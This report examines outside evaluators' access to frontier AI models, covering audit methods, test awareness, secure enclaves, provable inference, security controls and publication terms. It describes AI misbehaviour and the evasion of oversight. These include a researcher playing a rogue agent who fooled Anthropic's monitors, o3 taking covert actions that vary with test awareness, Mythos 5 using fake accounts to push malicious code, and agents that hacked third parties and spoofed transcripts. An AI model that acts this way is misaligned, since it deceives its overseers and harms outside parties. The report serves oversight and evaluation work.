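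METR's reviews vary in depth of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes relied only on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), and described their work as relatively lightweight. METR's October 2025 review also drew on interviews and test data, but a reader who saw only METR's name on both might give them equal weight. Casper and colleagues had argued in 2024 that evaluators should disclose their access for this reason. METR had much deeper access in autumn 2026 for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk had been low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

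The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 contains a clearer example of a finding that an outsider could not have made through an API. METR (2026) reports that the researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving AI agent and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

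The test therefore found weaknesses in the monitors but also gave METR a reason to worry less about them. That reason depends on a model having to write down its plans where a monitor can read them. METR had questioned a similar assumption about Opus 4 in October 2025, but planning an attack on a monitoring system is much harder for a model than not mentioning that it has noticed a test.

### Models that recognise a test

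Collecting more samples helps only if the model behaves in tests roughly as it does in real use. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 runs when the model treats the situation as real, and never when it detects a test. If it detects 90% of an evaluator's tests, the fault will appear in only one test run in 100,000. The evaluator will need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, and she won't be able to tell from the results that she needs so many.

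Researchers can edit a model's reasoning to measure how remarks about being tested affect its behaviour. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research with AVERI, describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI did this with OpenAI's o3 and measured its rate of covert actions, meaning concealed misbehaviour. When they removed remarks about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they added such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who only watched the unedited model would have seen little more than half the misbehaviour that appeared once the remarks were removed. Edited reasoning is artificial, so the higher rate may not match real use either, but both edits linked remarks about testing to fewer covert actions.

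A model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which Apollo Research cites, the model mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, while probes and other tools that read its activations found unspoken signs of awareness in 6.5%. In another analysis, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into text and found such signs 16% of the time where the model had written nothing about a test. These figures suggest that evaluators who rely on the model's written reasoning will miss many cases. The measured rate can also vary widely with the tool and the tests.

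Access to a model's internals offers a partial remedy. In Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a technique called steering to suppress the internal activity associated with being tested, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Apollo Research wants developers that use steering in their own tests to give outside evaluators an equivalent tool. Apollo would benefit from this access, but its request is reasonable because an evaluator without the tool cannot repeat the developer's experiment.

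Even with complete access to its own models, Anthropic has not settled how much test awareness matters. In its results for Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators using interpretability tools judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes.

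The AISI incident led to a similar problem. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have had better training, in which case the improvement should carry over to real use, or they may have detected that they were being tested, in which case it may not.

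Logs of ordinary use avoid part of this difficulty, because nobody set up the situations as tests. A model could still suspect that it was being tested, but it would then behave in real use as it does under evaluation, and the logs would record that behaviour. This is a good reason to give evaluators records of internal use as well as better tools for examining the model.

### Whether access produces evidence

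*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. Source code and training records describe how a company built a model, but an auditor still has to run it to see what it does. The paper also says that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, but that guarantee no longer holds for a model that can recognise an audit. The case for testing the finished system is still sound, because an embedded evaluator who studied only training records could miss obvious faults in the model's behaviour.

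Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues more broadly that an evaluator can read thousands of internal documents and still be unable to say how likely a model is to cause serious harm. The article appeared in September, soon after several AI companies had promised to let evaluators see their operations, and it focuses on how to make the evaluators' results useful.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why this is especially difficult for loss of control. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the benchmark. Companies also rarely make standard, structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra thinks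 auditors can be valuable, but worries that people are discussing verification before working out what an auditor would verify.

The results so far fit this objection fairly well. Che and colleagues got clear answers because they knew what the original model could do and had a benchmark to measure how much of that ability returned. METR could check whether its researcher got past a monitor. Whether a model would ever turn against its developer is a much less definite question, and nobody has a list of correct answers to check the results against. In its later work at Anthropic, METR had far more information than an API could provide but still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

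This weakens the claim that access alone will produce firm conclusions, but it is a poor reason to withhold access. As Apollo Research has argued, researchers need access to training runs to improve their methods for studying them. More information can also correct a conclusion that seemed firm only because the evaluator knew too little. For example, an evaluator limited to prompts would have been confident but wrong about most of the unlearned models.

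Evaluators can take steps to make their access more useful. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends treating an AI evaluation like any other scientific experiment and asking what it measured and which claims that supports. For instance, a refusal rate measured with the filters on supports a claim about the product but is weak evidence of what the model could do without them. In October 2025, METR similarly asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. Agreeing on this before the work starts makes it harder for either side to explain away an awkward result.

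Evaluators also need to know how often their methods fail. They can test this by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether a team that doesn't know about it can find it, as Anthropic did with the hidden objective. Suppose a method finds 18 of 20 planted faults with access to activations and only six without it. A developer would then have evidence for granting that access, and finding no faults with it would be a stronger sign that the model has none. Planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally in training, so the success rate on natural faults could be lower.

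## Whether access can be made secure

Evaluators have used fine-tuning and internal records to find things that prompting missed, but a developer will be reluctant to give them this access if doing so might mean losing control of the model. There are four main ways to reduce that risk. A research interface runs permitted operations on the developer's servers. A secure enclave is hardware that hides what it is processing, even from the computer's owner, and proves which software it ran. A cryptographic proof shows which model produced an answer without revealing the weights. Evaluators can also work in a guarded room on the developer's premises.

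| Method | Whom or what people must trust | Who can see the evaluator's questions | Main cost | Largest known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | The developer, to run the right model and leave the questions alone | Developer | Engineers to build and monitor it | Frontier models, mostly for queries |
| Secure enclave | The chip maker and the agreed software | Only the evaluator | Staff time to agree on each test | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
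| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the checking software | Developer | 70 to 95 times the computing | Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model |
| Guarded room | The evaluator, to keep secrets; the developer, to show complete records | Developer, if the test runs on its machines | Screening, supervision and travel | Unreleased frontier models and training records |

### A research interface

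A research interface for a closed model would work much as Northeastern's NDIF does for open ones. The developer's server would check that the evaluator's account allows each requested operation, then run the operation and record it. Bucknall and Trager treat sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting internals and modifying internals as separate types of access. A developer could therefore let an evaluator read activations but not change them.

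The form of the results affects how much data a researcher could take away. Suppose a model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 activations in each layer for every token. Recording them all for a 1,000-token answer would give her a billion numbers. If she instead uploads her probe and the server runs it, she needs only one score per answer. Bucknall and Trager's list of possible functions includes such custom calculations. The developer would have to check her code, though, because it could hide other numbers in the result.

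The developer would also need to limit queries and monitor them for suspicious patterns, since Charnock and colleagues warn that log-probabilities alone could reveal details of a model's size and architecture.

An interface protects the developer much better than the evaluator. Her questions pass through the developer's servers, so a held-out benchmark may stop being secret the first time she uses it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, a position paper from March 2025, argues that existing methods in general do too little to protect evaluators' privacy. Google has relied on contracts and a promise not to log the prompts. The evaluator cannot check that promise or confirm which model answered her.

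The interface barely slows the model down, but it takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may have few people who can set up such safeguards, and that those people may be busy. They suggest using common standards, which would shorten negotiations, and appointing one person to deal with each evaluator. Developers already let people query frontier models through this kind of interface, and sometimes fine-tune them. Remote work on activations is much more common with open models.

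### A secure enclave

On an ordinary cloud computer, an administrator can usually read whatever is in memory. An enclave encrypts its memory and denies the administrator access. When it starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of each layer of software, from the start-up code to the application, and signs the fingerprints with its own key. Anyone who knows the expected fingerprints can check them, a process called attestation.

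*Double Blind Evals* (2026), a technical report on the most advanced trial so far, explains that two organisations need both an enclave and a procedure for agreeing on what it will run if they are to keep their secrets from each other. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, calls this combination a "verifiable clean room". The auditor supplies the test and the developer the weights, and only the agreed results leave the enclave.

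The nonprofit OpenMined tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a rehearsal with public material. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of both, then submitted the code with rules on what could go in, what could come out and when it could run. Anthropic and AISI reviewed and approved the submission. The enclave then received the actual GPT-2 and dataset files through an encrypted channel, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

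The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, but moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Agreeing on the test was the slow part, and would presumably take much longer with a valuable model and company lawyers. The enclave hardware slows the chip by less than 5%, according to Trask and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties still had to be online at the same time.

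In August 2026, Google DeepMind used OpenMined's software, PySyft, for a test in which both the model's weights and the evaluators' prompts were real secrets. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, running in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI tested it with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the model's responses either.

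This is good evidence that two wary organisations can make the procedure work, but weaker evidence that it would work for the largest models. Flash-Lite, which Google calls "frontier class", was a small model and already a year old.

### An enclave test from start to finish

In this invented example, a university centre has 400 secret multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, and a developer has an unreleased model.

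1. They agree that the enclave will run the test once and release only the number of correct answers.
2. The centre writes a scoring program and tries it out on made-up questions and a small public model.
3. Both sides read the program, approve it and note its fingerprint.
4. The enclave starts and produces its signed report. If somebody has added a line that saves the questions, the fingerprint will be different and both sides will stop.
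5. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the centre sends the encrypted questions and answers. Only the enclave they have checked can decrypt them.
6. The model answers the questions, the program marks them, and the enclave releases one result: 212 out of 400.
7. The enclave shuts down and clears its memory.

The centre now knows that the model scored 53%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. It has learned almost nothing about the weights. A score between 0 and 400 can carry at most log₂(401) bits, which is less than 9. A model file of 810 gigabytes, the size of the largest Llama 3.1, contains about 6.5 trillion bits. Even if the centre had secretly included a program that hid pieces of the file in the score, it would need roughly 750 billion runs to copy the file.

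However, the centre cannot tell whether the other 188 answers were mistakes or refusals. The two sides could agree to release separate counts of correct, wrong and refused answers. This would raise the limit to about 16 bits, which is still a trivial leak. To find faulty questions or reward hacking, the centre would need to read the answers themselves, which an ordinary API would also show it. If the developer sees only a poor safety score, it doesn't know what to repair until the centre shares some examples.

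The centre also can't tell from the enclave whether the developer loaded the model it plans to sell. The enclave can record a fingerprint of the weights, but the centre needs something to compare it with.

### What an enclave leaves exposed

Size is one limitation, because an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the 810-gigabyte model would need at least 11 of them. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes an earlier prototype for safety benchmarks, listed this hardware's lack of support for several chips at once as a limitation. Using more chips also creates new ways for information to leak. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about a proprietary model. In their pilot, the outside researcher could see the model's full architecture, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would for a secret design.

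Software around the enclave can also fail. Security firm Trail of Bits examined a system that Meta built so that AI could process WhatsApp messages without Meta reading them. It uses confidential-computing hardware from AMD and Nvidia, as the 2024 pilot did. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, including eight serious ones that might have let an attacker get round the privacy protections. It also describes how Meta fixed problems the audit found, so the findings are a better argument for paying for an independent review than for avoiding enclaves.

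Physical access is harder to deal with. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an article on an Italian technology site, points out that Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 protection covers. Because the Google test ran in Google's own cloud, the evaluators still had to trust Google not to tamper with the hardware, though they no longer had to trust it not to read their prompts. A data centre owned by neither side would reduce this worry for the evaluator, but the developer would have to send its encrypted weights to somebody else's building.

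Developers may adopt similar technology for their own reasons. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which introduces a 2025 report with Pattern Labs (now Irregular), lists protecting the weights as one of two main purposes. In that design, which Anthropic called an early sketch, a security chip measures each stage of a server's start-up, and another server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements are correct. If developers eventually run their ordinary services this way, they could offer enclave tests without building a separate system for evaluators.

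### Cryptographic proofs and FlashProve

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers from several other institutions published FlashProve, a system that makes such proofs about a language model's answers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users currently cannot tell whether a routing service has substituted a cheaper model, or whether an attacker has altered the text on its way to them.

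The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value calculated from the weights that binds the provider to them without revealing them. When the model answers a prompt, the provider generates a proof that those weights produced the answer. The user can check the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights or trusting the provider's hardware. If the provider gives an evaluator and its customers the same commitment, the evaluator can also confirm that the customers are using the model she tested.

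The obvious drawback is the computing overhead, which *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts at 70 to 95 times. Even so, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve can generate proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights, at 110 tokens a second on one H100. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, so there is less to prove than its size suggests.

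At that speed, proving 400 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about an hour, but proving 1,000 agent runs of a million tokens each would take about 105 days on one chip. An evaluator could avoid most of that time by asking for proofs of a random sample. If a provider had secretly swapped the model in 5% of its answers, 100 random checks would have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one. For this to work, the provider must commit to all its answers before it learns which ones the evaluator will check.

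FlashProve is still a prototype, and the published speed is for an open-weight model. Its proofs can show which model replied, but not whether the model is safe or whether it recognised that it was being tested. The provider still sees the prompts, since it has to run the model on them.

Other cryptographic methods could hide the prompts too. Secure multi-party computation splits a calculation among several computers so that none of them sees all the data, and homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate directly on encrypted data. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that both add significant overhead, and much of the overhead of multi-party computation comes from the messages the computers exchange. For a secret benchmark, an enclave is more practical today.

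### A guarded room

Some material doesn't fit into an automated test, so an evaluator who wants to read training records and ask staff to explain them may have to visit the company. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use, including background checks, escorts, rooms for reading documents, and a ban on connecting personal devices to the company's wireless network. The evaluator gets a temporary account with access only to what she needs, and the company records which files she opens.

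These measures make it hard to carry away a file, but the developer still has to trust her discretion more than it would with an interface or an enclave. She also loses some privacy, because the developer may be able to read a secret benchmark she runs on its laptop, and she may find it harder to talk privately with a nervous employee. Speed is rarely a problem, but somebody has to screen her, prepare the material and answer her questions.

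Companies have already used on-site access for some of their most sensitive work, including METR's and Apollo Research's assignments. METR also spent six unpaid days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Even an evaluator who sees a great deal on site can be misled by false records, and may need to check transcripts against separate evidence, such as network logs, before trusting them.

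### RUSI's controls

Most of these methods also depend on ordinary security. The RUSI taskforce lists controls for weaponisation and for all of its seven risks except model manipulation, and says who should carry them out. The main controls are grouped below by who is responsible for them.

| Responsible | Main controls |
|---|---|
| Developer | Enclaves and other environments from which nobody can export data; interfaces limited to one task; isolated fine-tuning; least privilege; multifactor login and hardware keys; accounts that expire automatically; review of query patterns |
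| Developer and evaluator together | Vetting; session logs; security training; monitoring for unusual activity; safe storage of transcripts; checklists for ending access; contracts on expiry dates, destroying data and reporting breaches |
| Evaluator alone | None |

Least privilege, or giving people only the access they need, also limits what a thief can do with a stolen password. Automatic expiry closes accounts that people forget to close. Logs help the developer discover misuse, but only if somebody reads them. Vetting happens before any of this, and RUSI's list also includes a compulsory check of the evaluator's security.

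The empty row is a little misleading. Hurel and colleagues say elsewhere that evaluators should ask only for the access they need, and they can do this without a developer's help. METR's two incidents also began on systems that METR or its staff ran. A developer can require an evaluator to store transcripts safely, but the evaluator's staff have to put them in the right database.

In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for outside access and described companies' decisions as ad hoc. An evaluator who works with four developers might therefore have to pass four different security checks. The extra work could keep small organisations from applying, though large ones can manage it.

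### What a small university centre could afford

METR's security programme gives some idea of the work involved in holding sensitive material. According to METR (2026), by February 2026 the organisation had automated systems that prompted staff to confirm new logins and escalated alerts nobody had resolved within 12 hours. It also commissioned outside advice and held security tests and audits at least once a year, but these measures did not prevent the incidents in March and May.

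METR then hired a security lead, planned to add a full-time engineer and paid for more help from its consultants. It separated its public applications from its internal systems, logged more activity, made its credentials expire sooner and set spending alerts where it could. During the May attack, it switched off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated.

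A university centre with ten people could hardly copy all of this. As an invented example, suppose it has $1.5 million a year and each security specialist costs $150,000. Two specialists would take a fifth of the budget before the centre spent anything on equipment or testing. Small groups would face the same problem with any realistic salary. A university's central IT department could do some of the work, though it may know little about protecting unreleased models.

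The centre could save most of this money by not keeping sensitive material. It could query and fine-tune models through a research interface, leave the results on the developer's servers, and keep only summaries. It would still need, and could afford, hardware keys for logging in, a separate laptop for each sensitive project, spending limits, and somebody responsible for closing old accounts. To study training records, it could send two researchers to the developer's office for a few weeks, if their teaching allowed it.

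Enclaves may also be feasible for a small centre, because others have paid to develop the software. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation* records a grant of $10,943,400 over two years for OpenMined's work on testing frontier models in enclaves. In the 2024 pilot, each organisation needed only two ordinary servers, each with at least 8 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory, in addition to the shared enclave. A centre could rent this hardware, but it would also need someone able to check the code and the attestation, and a developer willing to spend time on a small partner.

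The real obstacle may be whether companies are willing to run such tests. Google's test involved its security, legal and engineering staff, and few companies would repeat that process separately for fifty universities. A standard procedure would make each new test less work. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that use PySyft and plans to use the results in developing voluntary standards.

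### Test environments after the summer of 2026

An enclave keeps people from reading a model or a benchmark, but it won't necessarily stop an AI agent from attacking a website. If the agreed program gives the agent an internet connection, the enclave will run that program as written. The incidents at AISI and Irregular therefore called for different precautions from those that protect weights.

In August, OpenAI promised to review outside testing. The review would cover how to identify high-risk tests, when to allow internet access or weaker safeguards, and what isolation and monitoring to expect. It would also cover how to handle credentials, when to stop a test, and whom to notify when something goes wrong. The company said it would bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers to improve common practice.

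Irregular had already gone further by pausing the affected tests, notifying the outsiders involved and adding safeguards to the test environment. It was also preparing a paper on how to run hacking tests safely. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the wider aim as keeping evaluations contained while still finding risks before release. METR also searched its own past evaluations, and by the end of August an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

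Some of the necessary changes are simple. Internet standards reserve endings such as ".test" and ".example", which nobody can register, so a made-up target with one of these endings cannot match a real website the way Irregular's did. Before switching off a model's safeguards, staff can also check whether the model could reach an outside website by trying to reach one themselves from inside the test environment.

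AISI's case is harder because it had connected the models to the internet on purpose. As a compromise, evaluators could put approved tools on a local server and block everything else. The test would then be less realistic, since a real attacker can search the whole internet for tools, and a low score might partly reflect tools missing from the server. If evaluators need the open internet, they can at least tell the model which actions are off limits, monitor its traffic during the test, and agree beforehand who can stop the test outside working hours.

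## Who controls publication, and how independent evaluators are

The measures that keep a developer's secrets from thieves and rivals also keep them from the public. An evaluator who reads training records inside a company learns things that nobody outside can look up, and her contract determines how much she may disclose. Readers of her report have to consider whether the developer removed anything important and whether she had a reason to go easy on the developer, such as a fee, a job offer or the hope of another invitation.

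### OpenAI's contracts in 2025

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. It calls them illustrative, so individual contracts may differ. Under these terms, assessors may use their results non-commercially for research, teaching or academic publication, as long as they do not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's advance permission. They must also send OpenAI anything they want to publish and get its written approval first.

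The definition of confidential information is very broad, and includes the assessor's own results, the terms of the contract, and anything produced by a model that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date. Suppose a team tests several versions of a model in July, OpenAI releases the final one in August, and the team wants to publish in September. Answers from the released version are no longer confidential. But the definition covers "versions and snapshots", so answers from an early checkpoint or a helpful-only version could remain confidential, and those answers are often the most informative.

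In one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential as long as they remain trade secrets. That exception could cover much of what an evaluator learns about training.

OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The published clause does not limit the review to those grounds and sets no deadline for a reply. A company could use such a clause to correct mistakes, but also to hold back an unfavourable report until after a launch. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have published reports on OpenAI's models after this review.

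OpenAI's formal power over publication had very little effect on at least one of those reports. Sato, who worked on METR's evaluation of GPT-5, listed what METR had redacted: some details and wording of its "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions.

### Evidence and conclusions under the 2026 terms

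More recent agreements let companies control which non-public evidence is released, but not what the evaluators conclude. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement, each company could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

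Anthropic agreed to a similar division for METR's work in autumn 2026. It had no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). But it could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research. In return, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

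Apollo Research's November agreement with OpenAI protects unfavourable findings more explicitly. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewarded and one on testing, internal use and detection. It can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, and it will list the questions it could not answer.

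Apollo has less freedom to report what employees tell it. It can publish information from those conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that staff ignored a monitor's alarm for a week. Apollo could publish the delay if the dates in the monitoring records confirmed it. Without such records, it would need OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

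This rule is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, but it gives OpenAI a say over the testimony most likely to embarrass it. A reader who learns that OpenAI declined to attest to something about its monitors will suspect a problem without knowing how serious it is. In the Hugging Face incident, some of the earliest clues were remarks by staff, which an evaluator might have struggled to confirm from records.

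| Agreement | What the developer controls | Limit on that control | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | Approval of the whole publication | No grounds for refusal in the published clause | Not covered in the excerpts; METR did list its GPT-5 redactions |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Disclosure of non-public evidence | No editorial control | Whether redactions mattered to the conclusions |
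| METR's research assessment at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | No veto over publication | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Redaction of confidential information; attestation of what staff say | No redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions and refused attestations affect the conclusions |

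The AI Evaluator Forum sets out minimum conditions in its AEF-1 standard and additional terms in its open letter. Under the letter's terms, embedded evaluators control what they write, and companies can redact only to protect a few critical interests, within a time limit. OpenAI's 2025 clause falls well short of the letter because it requires the company's approval, which gives OpenAI the final say over the text. Anthropic's terms leave METR in charge of its conclusions, but their restriction on "any non-public information" covers far more than a few critical interests. Apollo's terms come closest to the letter on unfavourable findings but are weaker on conversations with staff.

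### METR's study of research at Anthropic

The terms at Anthropic were first seriously tested on 5 November 2026, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The work took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and required the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

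Anthropic gave METR a great deal of material, including measurements from several stages of training and forecasts for a future model, but could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR could therefore question how Anthropic had interpreted a score, but could not rerun the test on an unreleased model to check the result.

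The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the score had risen before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points gained per month since October 2025) / (points gained per month before).

The estimate was about 1.9, meaning Anthropic had made nearly two years of progress at the old rate in one year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices, such as assuming a different distribution of task difficulty, give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

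When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain this, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see steady progress with one sudden jump, at Claude Mythos. Access to the scores of recent internal models made a lasting change in pace more plausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most employees could start using them.

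Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to tasks with clear instructions and results that are easy to grade. The team would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

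In interviews, one researcher said some experiments had not seemed worth a day or two of work per idea, but staff now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

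A twelvefold gain in personal speed is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the difference. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

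speed of finding methods ∝ √(labour × experimental compute).

If experimental compute stays on its old path, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when people search faster. Her estimate's agreement with the Slack polls is encouraging but may be a coincidence, since her inputs are uncertain and the polls are weak evidence.

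### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day, METR published its companion review of what Anthropic's August Risk Report said about automated research. In it, METR questioned whether the models of 15 July were still below Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had read both the public and private versions of the report.

The two versions of the report differed in how sure Anthropic sounded. In public, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative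 than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters here because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two to define "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", though for most purposes it would be meaningless, especially with such large uncertainty. The company meets the threshold if progress is, or soon will be, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Someone who read only the public sentence would probably have thought Anthropic was safely below two, when the private version made clear that it was too close to call.

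Anthropic's public sentence was a defensible summary of its central estimate, but it left out the doubt. By early November, the company was telling potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, reading METR's assessment alongside the policy, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. That conclusion depends on which earlier rate of progress is used as the baseline. METR used the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been rather slow for Anthropic, while the policy uses the fastest earlier rate, so progress could be twice METR's baseline and still fall short of the policy's threshold.

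Outsiders learned of this gap only because Anthropic let METR read the private report and publish the comparison. METR's access was useful here, even though it did not produce a precise measurement.

### What readers can check

Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

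Readers can still check some of the work. The published benchmark analysis shows how much the estimate changes under different assumptions, and readers can compare the trend in Anthropic's public models with the claimed acceleration. But they cannot confirm the scores of unreleased models, and they have almost no basis for judging the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

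*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the coming year. This may be the most important finding for policy, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. A reader who believes that a shortage of chips for experiments will soon slow progress therefore cannot find out how METR dealt with that possibility.

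News coverage removed some of the remaining detail. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) puts development at about twice the speed of a year earlier, but omits the range of 1.3 to 3 and the restriction to well-specified tasks. When most of the evidence is secret, people remember the headline number, and few of them will know how uncertain it is.

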